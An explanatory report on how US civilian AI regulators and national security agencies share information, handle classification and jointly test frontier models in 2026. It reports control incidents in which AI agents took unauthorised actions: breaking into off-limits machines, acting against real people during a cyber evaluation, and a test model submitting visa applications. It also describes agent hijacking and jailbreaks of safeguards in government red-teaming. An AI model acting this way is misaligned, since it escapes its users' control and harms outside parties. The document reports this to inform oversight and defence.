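# How civilian AI regulators and national security agencies share information, assess risks and handle secrecy

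## What do AI regulators and security agencies each know?

Civilian artificial intelligence (AI) bodies and security agencies both deal with the dangers of advanced AI, and each has information the other lacks. The civilian bodies test models, regulate the companies that build them or write technical standards, mostly in the open. Security agencies, which include the intelligence, signals, defence and cyber defence services, do part of their work in secret. A civilian tester may be running a new model before the public has heard of it, but have little idea what a hostile state would do with it. Even if a signals agency knows what that state is after, it may have no right to see the model.

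In the United States the matter became urgent in 2026, once AI models were good enough at finding software flaws to worry the people who defend banks and power grids. That June the White House issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models have cyber abilities strong enough to call for special handling. Until then, a small civilian unit in the Commerce Department had been the government's main contact for testing commercial models.

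### Civilian bodies

That unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signs voluntary agreements with AI companies and leads unclassified evaluations of what their models can do in areas such as hacking, biology and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. That title is CAISI's new official name. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The old abbreviation is still widely used.

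CAISI's great advantage is early access to models. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards or none. A tester learns little about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen if the model refuses to answer. CAISI has no power to compel companies, so it cannot stop one from ignoring findings it dislikes.

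The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, is the standards body. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) describes the agency's AI work as ranging from research and testing to guidelines and best practice. Companies adopt NIST's standards voluntarily.

Only Europe has a regulator in the full sense. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and to assess and reduce its risks. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information and access to a model, require a company to reduce a risk, have a model withdrawn, or fine a company up to 3% of its global annual turnover. The Commission says these powers are for cases where talks have failed. It prefers what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which it had been holding for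 a year before the powers took effect.

The fourth kind of civilian body is the consumer protection agency. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) deals with unfair and deceptive business practices in general, not just those involving AI. It can compel companies to hand over documents, while CAISI can only request them. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

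Civilian bodies between them have company reports, hands-on access to models and some legal power, though in the United States no single body has all three. They lack information about adversaries. A tester can measure whether a model writes working attack code, but can't learn from the tests whether anyone plans to use such code, against what targets, or how close they already are without the model's help.

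### Security agencies

National security agencies are responsible for answering these questions. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and protects the government's own communications. The Central Intelligence Agency gathers intelligence from human informants abroad. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The Department of Energy is also involved because its laboratories design the country's nuclear warheads.

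Testing AI models can require weapons expertise, because someone has to judge whether a model's detailed answer about a nerve agent or a warhead is correct, and the correct answer may be secret. CAISI therefore develops its evaluation methods with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and with the intelligence agencies. Its agreements with developers also allow testing in classified settings.

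It is harder to say how far ahead the security agencies are in testing. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, called the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to probe the top models for dangerous behaviour and to handle a sudden crisis in encryption. The claim about encryption is easy to believe, since code-breaking is the agency's purpose and some of its best tools are highly classified. The claim about testing seems inconsistent with CAISI's 40-odd evaluations, unless it refers to the scale of testing.

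The NSA has no right to access companies' AI models. In August 2026 one of its top officials said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*), which implies that it did not already have it. Companies take part in the testing programme voluntarily, and the NSA's deputy director did not name the participants.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, falls between the two groups. It is a civilian cyber defence agency that issues binding security directives to civilian government departments. It also deals with the operators of hospitals, water systems and banks, most of whom have never held a security clearance. The June order requires CISA to help rural hospitals and community banks get defensive tools, and to help the NSA and the Treasury build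 a classified test of AI models' hacking ability.

In theory, this makes CISA the natural go-between, but the agency has shrunk. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The Brennan Center is a legal institute that often criticizes the administration, so readers may discount its stronger language, but losses on that scale would weaken any agency that has to work with both regulators and security agencies.

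### What passes between them

Most of the traffic falls into four kinds.

An *incident report* is an account of something that went wrong, or nearly did, with an AI system. In October 2026 the NSA, CAISI, CISA and others published joint guidance on one important kind, control incidents, in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) takes significant real-world actions that its user did not intend. The NSA listed unauthorised network activity, the removal of sensitive data and break-ins to other systems as examples. A typical report might come from a laboratory whose agent found a security hole in the network during a test and used it to enter a machine that was off limits.

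A *software vulnerability* is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a model from April 2026, can find such flaws. A hospital that learns of one in its records system can fix it, but a criminal who learns of it first can use it to shut the hospital down. Because the same information is useful to both, a flaw is most dangerous between its discovery and the day the last user installs the patch.

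*Threat intelligence* is knowledge of who may attack, how, and what the signs would be. *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) reports a minimal example, the NSA's statement in December 2026 that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI companies. A company's security team can do little with that statement, because it would want to know which service is targeting which staff, and through what kind of message. Agencies are slowest to share those details.

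*Test results* are findings about what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. One example is CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, which CAISI lists publicly among its news. The Chinese company Z.ai released that model in June 2026 with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. Results from testing an unreleased American model without safeguards are more sensitive, because they could show people what the model is useful for.

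### How classification works

Classified information is information that a government has formally marked secret because its release could damage national security. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets out the American system, which has three levels based on the harm an official could reasonably expect from a leak. The levels are "Confidential" for damage to national security, "Secret" for serious damage and "Top Secret" for exceptionally grave damage. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage, and if there is significant doubt about the level, the lower one applies.

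To see classified information, a person must hold a clearance, sign a nondisclosure agreement and need to know the particular information. A clearance is a favourable decision on eligibility, made after a background check. Even with a Top Secret clearance, a chemist at CAISI will see an NSA report about a foreign weapons programme only if someone in government judges that the chemist's work requires it. The need-to-know requirement is awkward for testers, because they often cannot tell what information they need until they have seen it.

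Under the 2009 order, an agency that has received classified information may share it with another agency whose staff meet the three conditions, without asking the agency that produced it. The agency that produced it can require its prior permission by marking the document. If the NSA sends CAISI a report with that mark, CAISI may not show it to CISA until the NSA agrees.

Anyone who summarises or quotes classified material must also carry its markings over into the new document. If a paragraph of a CAISI test report contains secret threat intelligence, that paragraph is secret too. The order requires writers to mark which portions are classified, and says they should, where practicable, put a small secret part in a separate addendum so that the rest can circulate. Even harmless items can become classified when compiled, if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone. This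 could conceivably apply to an archive of a few hundred AI incident reports.

The need for secure rooms is a further limit. The most closely held intelligence is called sensitive compartmented information, and officials may store, use or discuss it only in an accredited secure room. These rules are set out in *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. The heads of intelligence agencies, or officials they appoint, accredit the rooms. A civilian body therefore needs an intelligence agency's approval to open one, and staff without access to such a room cannot join the discussion by phone from their desks.

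If the official who classifies a piece of information cannot settle on an earlier date for declassifying it, the standard term is ten years, and it can be as long as 25. Frontier models go out of date in months, so a finding about one may not become public until it is only of historical interest.

Between classified and public information is a large category called *controlled unclassified information*. The National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* defines it as unclassified material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires officials to protect. Trade secrets that a developer gives to a federal tester are a likely example. Each agency used to have its own labels, so two agencies might name and handle the same kind of document differently. According to the National Archives, a single scheme now covers more than 100 departments and agencies and allows sharing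 for any lawful government purpose, which is a much looser test than need to know. An incident report in this category can therefore reach most of the officials who might want it, whereas the same report might go no further than its first recipient if it were marked Secret.

### Why secrecy and regulation pull apart

Better forms and more secure rooms would ease some of these problems, but regulators and security agencies would still conflict because they have different purposes.

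Regulation depends on rules that companies can read in advance and decisions that come with reasons. A company facing a fine of 3% of its turnover will ask which duty it broke, and its competitors will want to know so they can avoid breaking it too. Courts and legislators need the reasons to tell a sound decision from a careless or corrupt one.

A security agency can lose its sources or make attacks easier by explaining what it knows. If it reveals how it knows that a foreign service is targeting an AI company, the foreign service learns which of its channels is compromised. If it describes an unpatched flaw, it helps readers exploit that flaw. In July 2026, President Trump said that one of his officials could declassify "whatever" he wanted, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*. A former official then said that a careless release could lead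 to the loss of cyber exploits, relationships with foreign governments and people's lives.

Officials can also keep information secret for worse reasons. The 2009 order forbids them to classify information to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. But when officials refuse to explain something, a person without a clearance cannot tell whether they have a legitimate reason or one of these.

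In the late-2026 dispute over encryption, VandeHei writes, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told both the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption, and the administration asked them to pause. VandeHei also writes that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slowed them, "like a secret regulatory regime". The claim is hard to check because VandeHei names none of the models that the administration rejected or pulled back. On the whole, the column approves of how the government and the companies cooperated. If the claim is accurate, a developer preparing its next model cannot look up what the last one failed on. The June order lets agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", which may help the company concerned but does nothing for its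 rivals or the public.

### An invented case

Suppose a signals agency intercepts messages in which a foreign hacking group boasts that, with the right wording, a popular AI model will write working attack code for a certain make of water pump controller. The controller has a flaw that its manufacturer has not yet patched. In the same week, a civilian tester is evaluating the next version of the model, and a regulator has the power to delay its release.

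If the agency doesn't share the intercept, the tester runs its usual cyber tests, which cover web servers and office software but not pumps, and the model passes. The regulator then has no grounds to delay the release. The company releases a version that writes the attack code faster, and some weeks later several towns lose their water, even though nobody on the civilian side made a mistake.

Now suppose the agency hands over everything, and the regulator publishes an order with reasons, as regulators normally do. The order names the controller and describes the trick. Criminals who had never thought about water pumps now know of a pump controller that has no patch. The hacking group recognises its own words, works out which channel the agency was reading and moves to another. The towns may still lose their water, and the agency will not hear about the group's next plan.

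There are options between these extremes. Agencies often shorten a secret report for wider use and add a tearline, below which the text is safe to share. Here the agency might ask the tester to try the model on industrial controllers this week without saying why, which is better than either. But if the tester finds nothing, it will not know whether it looked in the right place, because it never learned the wording of the trick. If it does find something, the regulator will have to justify a delay to the company, which will first ask why anyone thought to test pumps.

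## Who decides on security reviews of AI models in the United States?

No single official in the United States decides whether a powerful AI model may be sold. Since June 2026, the NSA's director has formally set the level of hacking ability at which a model needs special handling, and the developer chooses whether to let the government examine it. In practice, the Commerce Department used an export law that same month to make Anthropic cut off access to two models, and OpenAI held back a third at the government's request. Less than three years earlier, the closest thing to a federal reviewer was a new civilian institute that could only request access to models.

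### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, in November 2023, days after Biden signed an executive order on AI. The order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but the institute needed their consent to get access to the models. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let it test new models before and after release.

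The security agencies were involved in this from early on. In a national security memorandum of October 2024, Biden made the institute the government's main contact for developers who volunteered their models for testing, and told the NSA to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. A month later, the institute set up and chaired a testing group of several agencies, including the NSA.

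President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and presented the change as relief from regulation. CAISI continued the voluntary testing, and in early 2026 it was still the first office a developer would contact.

Anthropic upset this arrangement in April 2026 when it announced its Mythos model, which had hacking abilities well beyond those of earlier models. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) says the administration responded by shifting from a fairly free hand for the industry to a "more cautious, custodial stance". It dates the shift to two directives in early June: Executive Order 14409 and a national security memorandum four days later.

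### The draft that Trump rejected

According to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, Trump was due to sign a draft of the order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, had reportedly raised concerns. Trump signed a revised text in private on 2 June.

Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the signed order "nearly identical" to the draft that Politico published on 22 May. BGR found two notable differences. The draft let the government have a model for up to 90 days before wider release, and the signed order cut this to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. The draft also named NIST's director among the officials to consult, while the signed order names the Commerce Secretary, acting through that director.

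Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter window a minor win for the industry. He thought Sacks had won the delay but lost on the larger issue, because the government still sets the standard for which models count and has a say in who gets them early. In his view, the industry still had as much reason as before to fear that a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

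### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the White House order covers frontier models. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA) 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to build a testing process and a framework for cooperation with developers. Other officials only have to be consulted. The text mentions CAISI's parent agency but not CAISI itself.

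| Body | Building the tests and framework | Setting the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Leads jointly | No named role |
| NSA | Leads jointly | Decides |
| CISA | Leads jointly | Consulted |
| National Cyber Director | Consulted, on behalf of the White House chief of staff | Consulted |
| President's science adviser | Consulted | Consulted |
| Commerce, through NIST | Consulted | No named role |

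Clause (a) calls for a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests, of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies use it to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination. Read strictly, the wording lets the director set the threshold but doesn't say who judges each model. In practice, though, whoever sets a secret threshold and helps run the tests largely decides which models are covered.

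The definition is also too narrow to cover a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking, so a large part of CAISI's testing falls outside section 3.

**Clause (b)** describes the voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for trade secrets and against leaks by insiders.

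Under the order's framework, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", the organisations that get the model early. People often misdescribe this period. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes it as up to 30 days "before release", which most readers will take to mean release to the public. If a developer planned to give a group of banks access on 1 September, it could give the government access from 2 August. The order doesn't limit how long the banks could then have the model before the public got it, so that stage might last a week or three months.

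The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The stated purpose is to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. For example, a bank that can run the model on its own software in September has a chance to fix the flaws the model finds before criminals get the same help. Early access is also a commercial favour, since a bank left off the list has to wait. The order contains no criteria for choosing partners.

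The administration's defenders rely on **clause (c)**, which rules out reading the section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that this was hardly a concession, because the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without authority from an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress.

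Clause (c) has two gaps that later mattered. First, it limits only "this section", and section 5 of the order preserves the powers agencies already have by law. Second, under section 5 the order gives no one a right they can enforce in court, so a developer that thought the government was licensing its model by other means couldn't sue on the basis of clause (c).

### ONCD against Commerce

The list of agencies reflects a dispute over who should lead between the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates cyber policy from the White House, and the Commerce Department. Neither was formally given the lead, but the text gives ONCD the stronger position. Its director has a say in the threshold as well as the framework, and speaks for the president's chief of staff.

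The case for ONCD rests largely on the NSA, whose work it would coordinate. The order is about hacking, and the NSA knows things about real attackers that civilian testers don't. If a civilian tester reports that a model found forty flaws in a piece of software, the NSA may know that a foreign service has been using three of them for a year, and that a fourth would give access to a system nobody has broken into before. It can't tell CAISI most of this in an ordinary meeting. As a White House office, ONCD can also get the Treasury, the military and Homeland Security to act together, which would be awkward for CAISI, a unit several levels down in the Commerce Department.

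The case for Commerce is that CAISI already reviews models and companies are used to working with it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, made this argument in May 2026, before Trump signed the order. It noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had offered models for testing since 2024 and that other leading developers had just joined them. It took up a proposal by the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that would need no new law. Developers would show CAISI any model with materially new abilities a few weeks before release, so that officials could find the threats and respond through existing channels. The institute also worried about who would later control the system, and warned that a regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power".

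Another argument for Commerce is that CAISI can discuss its work openly. Most engineers at AI companies have no clearance, so they can't see or use classified test results. CAISI can also publish its methods for outsiders to criticize, which the NSA mostly can't do. The NSA also has its own interest in the outcome, because it may want to exploit flaws that a model finds in foreign software.

The security agencies have the better argument for deciding which models are dangerous at hacking, because the missing knowledge is mostly secret. Their argument is much weaker for dealing with companies week by week, judging biological risks and explaining decisions to the public. The 2024 arrangement tried to combine the strengths of both sides by including the NSA under a civilian chair. The 2026 order keeps both kinds of agency involved but puts the security agencies in charge, which probably matters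 most for what outsiders get to read afterwards.

### Ten days later

Commerce had only a consulting role under the order, but another of its bureaus, the Bureau of Industry and Security, had a much stronger power. It runs export controls, the rules on which goods and technology may go to foreigners, and on 12 June it applied these controls to Anthropic.

Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, essentially its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards for public use. Within days, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the department cited reports that people could get round those safeguards and use Fable to create cyber threats. It ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using the model and gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

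The order came in a private letter, sent at 5:21 p.m. according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on technology policy. It was an "is-informed" letter, which the government uses to notify a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter covered "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, according to Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. Under export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export, just like sending it abroad.

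An order about foreigners shut off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, according to an analysis by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, summarised in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

The department's reason for acting is less certain. ChinaTalk mentions a concern about a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to bypass its safeguards) and a phone call from Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also traces the decision to a jailbreak report from Amazon. Both outlets qualify their accounts with "apparently". If they are right, the most drastic step the government had yet taken against an AI model began with a tip from a company. Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic, which makes a purely commercial motive on its part less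 likely. The classified benchmark can't have played a part, because the agencies had until August to build it.

Commerce first eased the ban for Mythos 5. Under a letter quoted by Tech Policy Press, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide that model to the organisations named in an annex and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. This looks much like the trusted partner arrangement in section 3, except that the list was now part of a legal exemption. By 1 July both models were available again.

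Before that, on 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners. Its announcement, quoted by the Center for American Progress, said that the government had requested the limited release and that OpenAI had told the government which partners were taking part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, opened a post on the subject with "Bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the political risk firm Stratfor, goes further, saying that the administration applied pressure and that the federal government had vetted the partners. OpenAI's own words support only the claim that it told officials who the partners were, not that officials approved them.

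On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch. The wait had lasted twelve days.

### Is it licensing?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), written by Adam Conner for the Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case that the government's steps amount to a licensing regime. The centre is a liberal think tank that regularly opposes the administration. Conner concedes that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that together they do. The government now sets the standard a model must meet, influences who gets it first and tells the company when it may go on general sale. The ban on Anthropic's models gives the government's requests their force. OpenAI agreed to a limited release two weeks after seeing Anthropic lose its best products in an afternoon, so in Conner's view its consent was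 voluntary "in name only".

Conner worries more about abuse. With no public rules, an administration could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner shortly before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. It could hold up one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. Conner doesn't allege that either has happened. The article also acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done much the same. It calls for Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

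Conner (2026) repeats the licensing charge in *The Many Open Questions*, published in October in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The administration has not published the finished framework, and Conner notes that outsiders still did not know which models it covered, who had been allowed to read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. That last question would matter a great deal to Britain, whose own institute tests American models. Conner wrote both articles, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

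Transformer, a publication about AI policy, argued in June that the government had made the worst version of a licensing system because it acted after release, without formal testing or an agreed threshold. According to Small Wars Journal, Rozenshtein objects that the government has enormous power to treat frontier AI as a security asset but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argued that export law has to be stretched to serve this purpose.

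In reply, the administration relies mostly on the text of the order, which disclaims licensing in clause (c) and sets no penalty for developers that don't take part. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet issued with the order, presents Trump as removing burdens from the industry and cites the 2025 plan to get rid of "onerous regulations". Neither document addresses what Commerce did ten days later.

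Some critics believed the disclaimer and objected to what it said. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, approved of the order's design but thought its failing was that nobody had to take part. The piece was published on 5 June, a week before the ban.

One way to tell a request from a licence is to look at what happens to a company that refuses, but so far there is no clear example. Conner writes that the administration is punishing companies for not complying with its requests, but the Anthropic episode doesn't quite show this. Anthropic had released a model whose safeguards seemed to fail. It had not refused a review under the framework, which didn't exist yet. Commerce might have sent the same letter to a company that had cooperated with every request.

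The release of GPT-5.6 is better evidence. OpenAI wanted an open launch, the government wanted something else, and OpenAI waited twelve days until it had a go-ahead. During that time, the arrangement worked like a licence. It is harder to say whether it has worked that way since August, because the rules are unpublished and both sides have reasons not to disclose a delay. The claim in VandeHei's column that the NSA has sometimes slowed unreleased models would also suggest that the arrangement works like a licence, if confirmed.

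Calling the system "licensing" makes it sound more transparent and easier to challenge than it is. An applicant for an ordinary licence can normally read the criteria and appeal against a refusal, whereas Anthropic was given only a letter and 90 minutes. On 3 August, according to the law firm Spencer Fane, five Democratic senators asked what standards make a model risky enough to restrict and which legal powers, including export controls, the administration intends to use. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days.

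### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump added another body, the Super Intelligence Force, through a post on his social network, Truth Social. Its central task is "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" so that America keeps its lead, and it is also charged with protecting Americans' interests and improving their lives, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*. The force is also meant to work with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

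Four officials lead the task force: Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who chairs it; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, names only Clayton and Ferguson as its heads and lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks as other members.

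The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that this started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology, which makes the deadline 12 February 2027. By then the force should also produce a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the federal government's responsibilities. Members also agreed at the meeting to commission a study from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The second subject includes the biological dangers that section 3 of the June order leaves out.

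The force has limited powers. The White House says the first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. The force builds on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that AI chief executives signed in September and that Trump has called "morally binding". Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord, so ONCD remains closely involved. Michael will build a system for AI laboratories to report breaches and other problems early. The leaders also warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or weak corrective action, after a first case in which an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications.

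A warning like that needs legal backing, and the force has none of its own. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, reports that the force is concentrating on current law to get companies to behave responsibly. The obvious agency to apply that law is Ferguson's, which had already subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI.

Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, writes that Clayton may instead let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton knows this model well as a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees a private body that writes rules for stockbrokers and fines those who break them. But a statute gives the commission its authority over that body, and Congress has passed nothing comparable for AI. Without such a statute, a company that disliked the organisation's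 standards could presumably leave.

The pairing of Clayton and Ferguson is new and brings the conflict between secrecy and regulation into one committee. Clayton oversees agencies that may learn from an intercept that a company has hidden a break-in. Ferguson can take that company to court for deceiving its customers, but would need evidence that a judge and the company's lawyers could examine. Clayton would then have to decide whether the case justified the risk of exposing the source.

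## How do civilian and security testers assess a model together?

A joint assessment begins with an agreement on access and should end with the developer fixing problems before releasing the model to the public. Civilian testers run the publicly reported tests, while security agencies help decide what to look for and how to interpret the results. Outsiders cannot follow any single assessment from start to finish, but they can piece together the sequence from several partial accounts.

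### Getting hold of the model

In the United States, testers get access to models through CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, and CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had by then renegotiated the two older agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities.

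The agreements provide for tests before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research. NIST says they are meant to share information, encourage voluntary product improvements, and give the government a clear view of AI capabilities and of international competition. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, but NIST did not break them down by company or type of risk.

Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* says that the testing will take place in classified environments. NIST says only that the agreements "support" such testing, which means they permit it but don't promise it will happen.

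DiMolfetta explains that "access" can also mean several things: the NSA might use a model through a service that the company controls, run a copy inside a government system, or receive one to test the security of classified networks. A company that hosts the model can usually see what testers type into it, so the first arrangement is poorly suited to secret questions. In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, did not disclose whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased system.

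Testers then need the right version of the model. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block bad questions and answers. Testers can use a version without these protections to find out what the model can do, and the finished product to find out how much of that a user could access.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving government testers models that ranged from unprotected to fully protected. (UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body.) The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. OpenAI went further in some respects. Its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the British team could read the reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for misuse, and that the company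 switched off the system that would have banned the testers' accounts.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

Someone has to decide what to ask the model. In the United States, much of that work belongs to the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which CAISI chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced it on 20 November 2024. The founding members were:

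- the Department of Defense, including the NSA and the department's digital and AI office
- the Department of Energy, with ten national laboratories
- CISA and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency

By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part in the taskforce. It covers nuclear, radiological, chemical, biological and cyber risks, as well as critical infrastructure and conventional military uses. Its members develop tests, assess risks jointly and do red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

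NIST says that members lend expertise, equipment and other resources, but not who supplies what. Their ordinary work gives a fair idea. The energy laboratories employ weapons scientists, the NSA knows how foreign hackers operate, and CISA knows which water companies still run old software. Not everyone on the taskforce is there for weapons knowledge. Jessica Baweja, one of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's two representatives, is an applied research psychologist (PNNL, 2024).

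Anthropic credits governments with expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack, and how). But neither company's account includes an example of a test that began with a secret report. The closest public example is a filter for nuclear questions that Anthropic built with the Energy Department's nuclear security agency and described in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*.

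### Running the tests

Much testing can be done outside a classified setting. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that CAISI downloaded the open-weight Chinese model from a public website and ran it on its own cloud servers. CAISI then reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. Testers need a classified setting when the question, the correct answer or the target network is secret.

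Another reason to isolate the tests is that AI agents may act outside them. UK AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation.

Testers next compare the result with something. Under the June order, that is the secret hacking threshold set by the NSA's director. In its public work, CAISI compares models with one another, using a statistical method from school testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

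p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together from all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) scored it at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of success on a task are about 14 times DeepSeek's. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

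That overall figure would be a bad threshold for hacking because it weights five subjects equally. The two models scored almost the same on the mathematics tests, but on a set of hacking puzzles GPT-5.5 solved 71% and CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score at 32%.

### Telling the developer

The best documented report to a developer concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. CAISI had early access to it and attacked the released version in July 2025. It found two software flaws that it at first thought were useless to an attacker, then combined them with agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions take over an AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites.

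OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day, but the product was already on sale. CAISI's team needed people who understood both ordinary hacking and AI agents. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests the team needed classified information.

Testers at the British institute had longer to work on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. From May to August 2025, the two sides met about once a week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. The work produced more than a dozen detailed reports. By the end, a universal jailbreak (one that works on many different requests) required sophisticated methods and triggered many alerts along the way. One such jailbreak led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of fixing only that flaw.

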